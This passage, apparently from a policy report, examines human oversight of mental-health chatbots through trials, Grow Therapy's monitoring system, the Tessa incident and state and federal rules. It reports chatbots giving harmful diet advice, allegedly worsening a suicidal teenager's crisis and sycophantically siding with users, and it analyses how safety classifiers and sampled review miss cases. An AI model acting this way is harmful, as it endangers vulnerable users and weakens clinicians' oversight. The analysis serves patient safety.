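The counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals can both be right. If they are, the software detected the danger and repeatedly recommended help to a boy who had reported that asking for help did not work. A human guide who had made the same suggestion three times without result would have had good reason to phone his parents. Nobody can know whether that would have saved him, and a court may yet find much of the complaint wrong. But if ChatGPT kept referring him elsewhere, as the defence says, the helpline route was working as designed, and that route relies on the person in danger to act.

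OpenAI announced parental controls, including the alerts to parents, after the Raines sued. A California court has since grouped their case with others in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further complaints against the company, filed by eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in October 2026, that make a wide range of accusations.

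### When the tool stops

The Raines argue that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Ending the discussion is harder to defend than the other two steps. Ajmani and colleagues point out that a person who turns to a chatbot in a crisis is looking for help. Suddenly closing the conversation may leave them with none. But continuing it is dangerous if the chatbot is making things worse, as the Raines allege.

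Losing the tool may do harm even without a crisis. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argue that people who have become attached to an AI system may feel distress or grief when it disappears. Users can also feel they have lost a system that is still online if a safety update or a new model changes it enough. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, described loss and mourning after its maker removed some intimate features. In human therapy, clients whose counsellor ended treatment felt less ready for it to end, and more disappointed, than clients who had agreed on the ending.

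This evidence is indirect, and Kelly and colleagues present the effects as a hypothesis. If symptoms return after a tool shuts down, the patient may be grieving for it, missing its practical help, or relapsing as she would have anyway. A trial could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning patients to a gradual or sudden ending.

Their advice is still sensible, because most of it takes little effort to follow. They recommend planning the ending before treatment begins, giving notice, and reducing contact gradually where possible. People with suicidal thoughts or a recent crisis should get a longer taper, an earlier referral and a human who oversees the change. If the tool has to stop at once, it should explain why, acknowledge that the loss may hurt, and help the patient write down how she will cope and whom she can contact.

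If the system automatically pauses an upsetting exercise at two in the morning, the AI guide can keep talking with the patient about safety until a clinician calls. If no clinician is on duty, it should tell her that nobody from the clinic will read her messages before nine and help her reach someone who is available now. Patients may prefer this to a comforting reply that implies somebody is watching, since participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study ranked honesty above warmth.

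## What human oversight have trials and services kept?

A patient who writes to an AI guide at night usually reaches only software. In most of the trials that support such software, however, staff read the messages, made phone calls or sat in the room. The trial results therefore come from software and staff working together, and the staff often did more than the word "automated" suggests.

### Staff in the room and on the phone

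gameChange is a virtual-reality treatment for people with psychosis who find it hard to go out. A virtual coach guides them through about six half-hour sessions in which they practise everyday situations, such as taking a bus. Daniel Freeman and colleagues tested it with 346 patients in England and published the results in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2022. After six weeks, patients who had the treatment avoided everyday situations a little less than those who had only their usual care (by 0.18 standard deviations) and found them less distressing (by 0.26).

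In gameChange, an automated coach gave most of the instruction, and a mental health worker was in the room during sessions to help with the headset and to watch for distress and respond to it. The worker did not have to be a therapist.

The human work is less visible in an anxiety programme from ieso, a British company that provides typed therapy for the National Health Service (NHS). Its app used AI to interpret what people typed, then answered mostly with replies that clinicians had written in advance. In *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, Palmer, Marshall and colleagues gave the app to 299 adults for up to nine weeks. They compared the results with the records of similar NHS patients rather than a randomised control group. Anxiety fell by 5.4 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.9 points for people waiting for treatment, 6.0 for face-to-face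 therapy and 6.6 for typed therapy. By the researchers' criterion, the app was about as good as face-to-face therapy but narrowly missed being as good as typed therapy.

Clinicians spent a mean of 1.6 hours with each participant, roughly a quarter of the time in a typical British course of therapy for this condition. Nearly all of this time came before or after the treatment. The opening assessment averaged 66 minutes, about two thirds of the total. Most of the rest was spent on discharge appointments, which 173 people attended. Only 46 people had a review appointment during the treatment, so clinicians spent an average of about five minutes per participant on appointments while it was under way.

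The 1.6 hours include only clinicians' appointments. Research coordinators also phoned every participant once a fortnight, sent reminders to anyone who fell behind, and reported signs of risk to a clinician. Clinicians withdrew ten people after talking to them, because they met an exclusion criterion or the programme did not suit them. Eighteen of the paper's 20 authors worked for ieso.

### Staff who read the conversations

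Staff have more to check when a chatbot composes its own replies. The best-known chatbot of this kind is Therabot, which Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson developed at Dartmouth College. Their 2025 trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested it in people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Digital Health Insights, the trial enrolled 210 adults. Half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others had no treatment. Depression symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with anxiety.

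Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* notes that clinicians monitored Therabot's responses. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, or about once for every four users. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. The word "corrections" suggests that these replies had already reached the user. If so, staff watched Therabot closely, but it did not have a human in the loop in the strict sense.

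CrisisTalk describes a Therabot design in which users in a high-risk chat could keep talking to the chatbot while it tried to provide crisis intervention. Heinz's more recent plans also involve a clinician. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he describes a patient who leaves a therapy session with an exposure exercise and does it with the chatbot's help.

A larger trial had clinicians on call around the clock. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to use Kai, a chatbot that works inside ordinary messaging apps, for 12 weeks, to attend weekly group therapy, or to join a waiting list. Anxiety ended about 2.2 points lower with Kai than in either of the other groups. Depression was 2.0 points lower with Kai than on the waiting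 list, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ.

Much of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, analysed 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai, but rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both the group-therapy and waiting-list groups, at a time of prolonged security tension in Israel. Keeping students steady through such a period is worthwhile, but the result is weaker evidence that a chatbot can outperform good therapy, because group therapy reduced anxiety no better than the waiting list did.

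Kai's software screened messages for signs of acute distress and sent users crisis-line details when needed. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student directly. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a support team available 24 hours a day. The *JAMA Network Open* abstract does not report how often the team stepped in, which another service would need to know to decide how many staff to hire.

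Anat Shoshani led the trial and is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she calls the chatbot "augmentation" rather than replacement. She told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that such a system needs constant monitoring by clinical professionals. Dolan also reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. If a service copied the chatbot but not the support team, some of those users might have no professional monitoring them.

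### Checking afterwards, or hardly at all

Clinicians can also check a safety system afterwards, as ANTIDOTE's researchers checked its teaching. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults for up to a year while they used Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI trained on mental health conversations. Depression and anxiety fell considerably on average, but the study had no control group, and 57% of participants followed a pattern the researchers classed as non-response.

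Ash's safety classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions. Clinicians confirmed that all 76 were true cases and that Ash had given those users information about human support, crisis lines or emergency services. They also read a random sample of 1,200 sessions to look for crises that the classifiers had missed, and found none.

This is better evidence than most companies offer, because the clinicians looked for missed cases as well as false alarms. But finding no missed crises in 1,200 sessions is compatible with about 17 missed crises in the whole set, which would mean a sensitivity of about 82%. The absence of false alarms also suggests a high threshold for flagging, which tends to miss more true cases.

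Ash's low rate of deterioration also needs careful interpretation. Depression got reliably worse in five of 217 people by the sixth week, but that count excludes the other 82 participants. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it left out anyone who tried Ash, felt worse and quit immediately. Three of the five researchers are current or former employees of Slingshot, another holds shares as an adviser, and the fifth has received a research grant from the company.

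Limbic came closest to testing an AI guide without staff. The company randomly assigned 540 American adults to six weeks with its app, Limbic Care, or with a PDF workbook that taught the same material. App users spent 3.8 times as long on the material, but their symptoms improved no more than the workbook group's. No therapist took part, but clinical researchers read weekly reports of adverse events so that they could refer anyone in serious trouble to crisis support.

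Limbic's trial had the least human help and one of the least impressive results for symptoms. However, it compared the app with a real self-help treatment, which is a much harder test than a waiting list or no treatment. Its result therefore does not mean that staff produced the benefits in other trials.

Researchers can also supervise a chatbot by controlling when people use it. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers switched access on and off so that participants in the AI group could talk to the chatbot only during scheduled sessions. This makes the comparison with human therapy fair, but it excludes conversations at night, when nobody is on duty.

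The table sets out what each treatment's main trial kept.

| Treatment | Design and main result | Who was left out | Who watched | How often staff stepped in | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gameChange | Randomised, 346 patients with psychosis; small gains over usual care at six weeks | People with active suicidal plans, among others | A mental health worker in the room | Present at the sessions | 12 serious events in nine treated patients, eight in seven controls |
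| Therabot | Randomised, 210 adults; symptoms fell more than with no treatment | People taking medication for the condition | Clinicians and researchers who monitored replies | 15 times for safety, 13 times to correct replies | No count in the abstract |
| ieso's programme | 299 adults with anxiety and matched outside controls; similar to face-to-face therapy | People at significant risk of harm, or with severe depression, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder | Clinicians, and coordinators who phoned every two weeks | 47 review appointments; clinicians withdrew ten people | None serious; one migraine and two reports of insomnia |
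| Limbic Care | Randomised, 540 adults; more use than a workbook, similar symptoms | People who reported a risk of self-harm or were in therapy | Clinical researchers who read weekly reports | No count | 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an event; none serious and related to treatment |
| Ash | 299 adults, no control group; symptoms fell on average | People with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance problems | Clinicians who reviewed flagged sessions | 76 sessions reviewed | Depression worsened in five of 217, anxiety in four |
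| Kai | Randomised, 995 students; less anxiety than with group therapy or waiting | People with acute suicidal thoughts or psychosis, or already in treatment | Licensed clinicians, at all hours | No count in the abstract | None serious; brief distress in four of 336 |

### Why supervised results do not establish unsupervised safety

When staff step in, nobody finds out what would have happened without them. If Therabot's 15 safety interventions involved 15 different people, the share of users who could have come to harm without staff ranges from zero, if Therabot's own response would always have been enough, to about one in seven, if it would always have failed. The trial's results are consistent with any figure in that range. A low rate of harm under supervision may reflect good software, good staff or users who were never in much danger.

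Staff can affect the benefits as well as the harms. A participant who expects a phone call every fortnight has a reason to open the app, as the supportive accountability model predicts. Palmer and colleagues attribute part of their result to the support service. If a service bought the app but dropped the calls, more people might stop using the app, even if the software worked just as well.

Like the trials of unguided treatment, nearly every trial in the table excluded people at high risk of suicide. Some trials also select heavily before anyone uses the software. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* screened 2,161 people referred to a London NHS service and randomised 76 to the chatbot Wysa or a control group. Depression changed by almost the same amount in both groups, and 30 of the 76 were lost to follow-up. Such a sample provides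 little evidence of how the chatbot would serve the 2,085 people who were screened but not randomised.

The trials are also too small to rule out rare serious events. None of ieso's 299 participants had a serious adverse event, and ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports none in the Kai trial, where 336 students used the chatbot. Even with both groups combined, the true rate could still be nearly one in 200, which would mean almost 500 serious events in a service with 100,000 users.

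Counts of milder events depend on how researchers look for them. Limbic asked people every week about any new physical or mental health problem, whatever the cause, and more than a third reported one. ReachMD reports brief increases in distress in only four of the 336 students who used Kai and five of the 331 in group therapy. But average anxiety in the group therapy arm rose by more than a point, so many more than five of those students must have felt worse. That makes the low count for Kai's users weak evidence that few of them felt worse.

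The supervised trials still support offering the same software with the same staff to similar patients. A company that removes the staff is offering a different treatment and needs new evidence for it.

### How Grow Therapy supervises at scale

In a large service, staff cannot phone everyone or read every message. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Grow Therapy oversees an AI coach that helps clients reflect and practise skills between therapy sessions. Grow connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, and clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach in about ten months. The system is human-on-the-loop, meaning that people supervise it but do not approve its replies in advance.

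Much of the oversight happens before a client uses the coach. Licensed psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which prohibit it from diagnosing, recommending medication, changing a treatment plan, guiding work on trauma or handling a crisis. The company tests new versions in simulated conversations. In one, the simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more of his prescribed medicine than he should. Another language model scores the coach's replies, and the company compares a sample of those scores with human ratings.

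In real conversations, a separate safety model reads each message while the coach prepares its reply. If the safety model detects a milder concern, the system asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If it detects active suicidal thoughts or another serious danger, the system pauses the conversation, shows the national crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

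An automated evaluator scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and clinicians then review a selection. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and check a random sample of unflagged conversations.

In this review, clinicians noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. A client who wants help with a racing heart may be alarmed when the coach stops and displays a suicide line. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report fewer unnecessary interruptions and no loss in detecting real concerns. They give no numbers for either claim, although raising a threshold usually reduces sensitivity somewhat.

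The clinicians also found the coach taking clients' side in quarrels with other people. As a conversation went on, the coach had more of the client's account in memory and echoed it more. Grow shortened the coach's memory, and the coach then scored better on avoiding sycophancy. But a shorter memory could make it harder for the coach to connect widely spaced hints of distress. Peart and colleagues found that most models already do this badly. The safety model may compensate if it can still read the earlier messages.

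### What the fourfold finding means

Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations that the evaluator had flagged as low quality as in unflagged ones. This is Scult and colleagues' main evidence that the selection works. It is a good reason to read flagged conversations first, but it doesn't show that the flags catch most of the problems.

Suppose the evaluator flags 5% of conversations, and clinicians would find a problem in 8% of those and 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the flagged ones would contain 400 problems and the unflagged ones 1,900. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would miss more than four fifths of the problems. At these rates, the evaluator would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half the problems, which would be about 70,000 of Grow's conversations. The article does not report what share the evaluator flagged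 or how many conversations clinicians read.

Scult and colleagues also do not report the safety model's sensitivity, how many alerts it raised or how quickly therapists responded to them. The finding about low-quality conversations does not provide this information, because a conversation's quality does not establish whether it was safe. They do report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but this figure comes from automated analysis of the clients' words and does not measure symptoms.

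Three of the five authors are Grow employees, one is an adviser, and one is working with the company on research. They know the system from the inside, but they also have an interest in concluding that this form of oversight is enough.

Every client in Grow's system already had a therapist, so an alert goes to someone who knows the client and has a professional duty to them, though that person may not see it until morning. When someone downloads a chatbot from an app store, there may be nobody to notify. Scult and colleagues call their framework widely generalisable, but a service without therapists could copy the software and the sampling and still have no such person to alert.

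### Should a person check every reply?

Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every reply is impractical and may even reduce safety. They base this on vigilance research, which studies how well people watch for infrequent events. As a system improves, its reviewers spend more of their time looking for rare mistakes, which people do badly.

The classic experiments on sustained attention date from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a dial and responded when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that, but they were still catching nearly three quarters at the end of the two-hour watch.

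People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Therabot's inappropriate replies were far rarer than one in 100.

More recent studies have tested how well clinicians check AI output. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained a potentially harmful error. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors, and 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. A therapist who approves an AI guide's messages has a similar task.

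A wrong suggestion can also lead experts to abandon a correct judgement, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside a rating they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

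These results are a serious problem for any service that treats a clinician's approval as proof that a reply is safe. They are a weaker argument for dropping approval, because doctors who miss two thirds of the errors still stop the other third from reaching patients. Neither these studies nor Scult and colleagues compared full review with a system like Grow's, so there is no direct evidence that reading fewer conversations makes patients safer.

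Human-on-the-loop review has the same weaknesses. A clinician who opens a conversation that the evaluator has already scored may defer to the score, as the radiologists did. The evaluator may also miss the kinds of mistakes the coach makes, since both are language models. Reviewing random samples helps find common faults but rarely catches unusual ones. If a dangerous reply occurred in one conversation in 10,000, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At that rate, about 35 of Grow's 352,649 conversations would contain a dangerous reply.

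The case for having staff read everything is strongest when the software is new, because they can notice failures that nobody thought to build a detector for. Therabot's staff found 13 bad replies in roughly 26,000, and a sample of one reply in 20 would probably have contained only one or none of them. Full review also gives a service the record it needs to decide what its detectors should look for.

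A service can also make its reviewers' reading more reliable. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half-hour watches with rest, or when he told them whether they had caught each signal. Reviewers could likewise work in short shifts. The service could also mix known bad replies into their queue, tell them whether they caught each one, and count how many they miss.

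The better arrangement depends largely on how soon the patient needs an answer. iCBT therapists typically reply within a day, so a therapist could approve an AI draft without a noticeable delay. A patient who is panicking during an exercise cannot wait for approval, so the AI guide has to act alone while people monitor for problems. The same service might reasonably use both arrangements, and temporarily return to having therapists approve every message whenever the software changes.

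### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, learned how much such a change can matter through Tessa, a chatbot it offered to teach people skills for improving their body image. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, published in 2022, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had found that Tessa slightly reduced concerns about weight and shape. The version they tested gave replies that people had written in advance.

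In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its telephone and chat helpline, shortly after the helpline's staff had voted to unionise. The charity planned to keep offering the chatbot Tessa, although it said that a chatbot was not a replacement for the helpline. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa. It advised her to lose weight by counting calories and weighing herself regularly, habits that can sustain an eating disorder.

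Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram. A NEDA official at first publicly denied her account, and Maxwell supplied screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason also tried Tessa and got similar advice. NEDA took the chatbot offline within about a day of Maxwell's post.

Kate Wells reported for NPR in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature after the research. Cass said the change was covered by its contract with NEDA, the charity responsible for the chatbot, but NEDA said nobody had told it. The trial had therefore tested a different version of the chatbot from the one users were now getting.

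NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such replies before. Maxwell may have been among the first to receive one, or others may have received them and said nothing, since someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight. A detector for suicidal messages would not have helped, because Maxwell had written nothing alarming and the advice would have seemed normal on a diet website. She recognised the danger because she knew what such advice could do to a person with an eating disorder.

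## What human role do laws and regulators require?

When Tessa failed in 2023, American law barely addressed who must supervise a mental-health chatbot. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from the app maker Veisund, counts 18 laws in 16 states on therapy or companion chatbots, none of them in force before May 2025. There is still no federal statute, so what an AI guide may do depends on where the patient lives.

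### Illinois and the ban on detecting emotions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans without approval. The act also bars AI from "therapeutic communication" with clients, which it defines broadly enough to include reassuring someone in distress. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

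Professionals may still delegate scheduling, billing, record-keeping and finding outside services for clients to AI. They keep "full responsibility" for everything the software does. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first agree in writing to the use of AI.

The act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", a phrase it does not define. On a plain reading, this covers software that infers fear from a face or a heartbeat. It probably also covers a safety classifier that checks patients' messages for suicidal intent, since an intention is a mental state. An alert triggered whenever a patient's answer to the suicide question reaches a set score may fall outside the ban, because it follows a fixed rule and Illinois defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

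One clause allows AI to track clients' progress, but only with anonymised data and a professional's review. Because the data is anonymised, a clinic could use it to learn that many patients get stuck on the fourth module, but not to identify a patient who needs an urgent phone call.

The Illinois act is meant to protect patients, but its ban on detection applies only to licensed professionals. A company that runs a general chatbot and does not offer therapy can screen its users for suicidal messages, while a therapist who did the same for her own patients might be breaking the law.

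### Other states have mostly left monitoring alone

Colorado's legislators considered the same ban and dropped it. According to LegiList's *HB 1195*, the bill as introduced would have stopped therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. The version that passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, omits that ban. It lets therapists use AI to collect mood ratings, symptom counts and sleep data, and to analyse a client's progress if a professional reviews the analysis.

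Colorado is much stricter about conversation. A therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only if the therapist is taking part at the same time, and the act specifies that reviewing the exchange afterwards does not count. This rules out human-on-the-loop supervision of treatment, as well as the delayed feedback typical of iCBT if an AI guide talks with the client in between.

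However, the act exempts tools for coaching, therapeutic homework, mood monitoring, safety planning and similar uses if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. A coach like Grow Therapy's might qualify, but an AI guide that treats depression would not.

Rhode Island allows an AI guide to do more. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), AI may communicate therapeutically with a patient who has an established relationship with a licensed provider, and the provider must exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight". Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that tools for emotional support also require the patient's written consent. AI may not determine the treatment plan. The bill was to take effect on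 passage, in June 2026, though Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the date as January 2027.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) allows a professional to use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". It does not specify when the review and approval must happen. A therapist who approves each message would clearly comply, but one who approves a course of AI-guided exercises in advance might not.

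Nevada's law took effect in July 2025, a month before Illinois's, and leaves clinicians the least room. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) lets them use AI only for administrative support, such as billing and organising session notes. Screening patients' messages for distress is hard to classify as administrative support. The act also forbids companies to offer AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it, and sets penalties of up to $15,000. That wording covers a purpose-built AI guide but probably not a general chatbot, even if far more people confide in one.

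Utah permits mental-health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) restricts what companies do with users' information. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah law aims to regulate AI mental health chatbots* explains that a chatbot must also disclose that it is not human before first use, when a user returns after seven days away and whenever a user asks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) notes that the law covers only generative AI and excludes tools with scripted replies. It therefore would not have covered the original Tessa, though it might have covered the version that gave diet advice.

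| State | May AI treat a patient in conversation? | May a clinician use AI to monitor distress? | What must the clinician do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | Apparently not, if the AI detects emotions or mental states | Take full responsibility for what the AI does |
| Nevada | No, if it is specifically programmed to give care | Probably not | Check AI-generated records for accuracy |
| Colorado | Only while the therapist takes part | Yes, with review | Review the AI's output |
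| Rhode Island | Yes, within an established treatment relationship | The act has no specific ban | Exercise reasonable oversight |
| Vermont | Yes, if a professional reviews and approves the services | The act has no specific ban | Review and approve the services |
| Utah | Yes | The chatbot law has no specific ban | The law requires no clinician in each conversation |

Lists of states that ban AI therapy can include states with much narrower laws. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but Tennessee forbids only advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska has a similar rule, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Neither law requires a human to supervise a chatbot that is talking to a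 suicidal patient.

California nearly joined the stricter states. A bill to limit how therapy providers use AI passed 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The state's licensing board for therapists had taken a "support if amended" position (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

States can also use older laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over one that allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* describes the suit as the first known case in which a state medical licensing authority has used its professional practice law against a chatbot.

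### Crisis rules for companion chatbots

Separate laws cover chatbots that keep people company. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found such laws in 12 states. Those in California, New York and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. An AI guide that builds a continuing personal relationship with a patient could fall under these laws, depending on how each state defines a companion.

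California and New York require operators to have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to report how they handle these situations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Neither state requires an employee to read the conversation, phone the user or find out whether the user contacted the service. The legal minimum is therefore an automatic helpline message, and most people who see one probably do not call.

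California has gone further for children with a law, signed in September 2026, that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit could find a faulty classifier before it misses a user in distress, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is on duty at night.

### The medical-device route in the United States

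Software marketed as a treatment for a mental disorder can count as a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency has cleared digital treatments with prewritten content, including Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that patients use alongside their usual care. By November 2025, it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

That month the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, how it should assess one. The members considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then versions that could be bought without a prescription, make diagnoses, or treat children. They thought such chatbots could improve access to care. They also wanted a way to connect patients in danger with a human, and monitoring after release.

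Monitoring after release matters because trials are too small to rule out rare serious events and, as with Tessa, the software may change after the trials end. Medical device makers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. A company that sells its chatbot as a wellness product generally has no such duty.

In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO, tied to a Medicare payment experiment. Selected companies may supply digital devices for conditions including depression and anxiety before the FDA authorises the devices, provided the companies collect data on how patients do. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products, which it mostly does not regulate if their makers claim only that they help with things like stress or sleep, not that they treat a disease. Neither the pilot nor the guidance specifies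 how a person must supervise an AI guide.

Several states now rely on the FDA's judgement. Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the agency has cleared. Vermont allows authorised products if a professional prescribes or recommends them. Colorado exempts products that the agency has authorised, or has chosen not to regulate, for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. Since companies usually seek authorisation to claim that a product treats a condition, this exemption may help very few of them.

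### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of the Illinois act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, published guidance on digital mental-health technology in February 2025. Under the guidance, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a condition, and its own functions contribute enough to that purpose. A diary that only stores a patient's entries would not usually qualify, but a program that analyses the entries and adjusts treatment for depression probably would.

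The level of risk determines whether the maker can certify the product itself or needs an outside body to check it. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices after release. These rules do not require a therapist to be present, but the maker must show that its product is acceptably safe and might need a therapist to achieve that.

The European Union comes closest to Illinois in regulating the detection of emotions, but its AI Act, which has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the face, the voice and bodily signals, so a classifier that reads only typed messages falls outside the definition.

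The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. A university could not rely on it to look for stressed students with cameras, even for the sake of their wellbeing. The exception would much more plausibly cover a certified device that monitored a student's distress during treatment for a phobia. Illinois, by contrast, restricts detection specifically when a licensed professional uses it.

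Outside workplaces and schools, EU law allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so the people exposed to it must be told and a competent person must oversee it. That person must understand the system's limits, be able to overrule or stop it, and be aware of automation bias. These oversight duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

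### Prescribed AI and over-the-counter AI

Professional bodies have focused on what clinicians and patients should do now. Under the American Psychological Association's ethical guidance of June 2025, psychologists remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help and should tell patients when they use AI. In a health advisory that November, the association warned people not to substitute chatbots or wellness apps for care from a qualified professional. It also encouraged clinicians to ask patients about the chatbots they use, which could reveal much that patients would not otherwise mention. Rhode Island's act makes the provider responsible for monitoring the client's safety after such a conversation.

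A report on AI and mental health care from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences distinguishes AI that a clinician prescribes and monitors from AI that people use like an over-the-counter remedy. A clinician who prescribes AI has judged that it suits the patient, and can follow her progress and stop the treatment. Someone who downloads an app on her own has to judge whether it suits her, whether it is working and when to get help.

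The comparison with painkillers is limited because a box of painkillers contains the same dose every time and carries a warning about how many to take, while a chatbot gives different replies to different people and can become less reliable as the conversation gets longer. Depression can also impair the judgement people need to use an over-the-counter treatment.

The value of the prescribed category depends on the monitoring that comes with it. If a doctor recommends an app at the end of an appointment and never asks about it again, the patient is in effect using an over-the-counter product that a professional has endorsed. Vermont's requirement that a professional review and approve services might prevent this, but its wording does not clearly require the professional to monitor what happens afterwards.

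### Would strict rules protect patients or drive them elsewhere?

Supporters of strict rules argue that therapy needs someone with training, a licence to lose and a duty to the patient. Senator Judy Amabile, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats that legislators could not let chatbots "replace certified mental health providers", and pointed to lawsuits over deaths. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) raised the concern that people rely too heavily on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. These rules also address deception. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist", available in a few clicks, that calls itself an expert in empathy.

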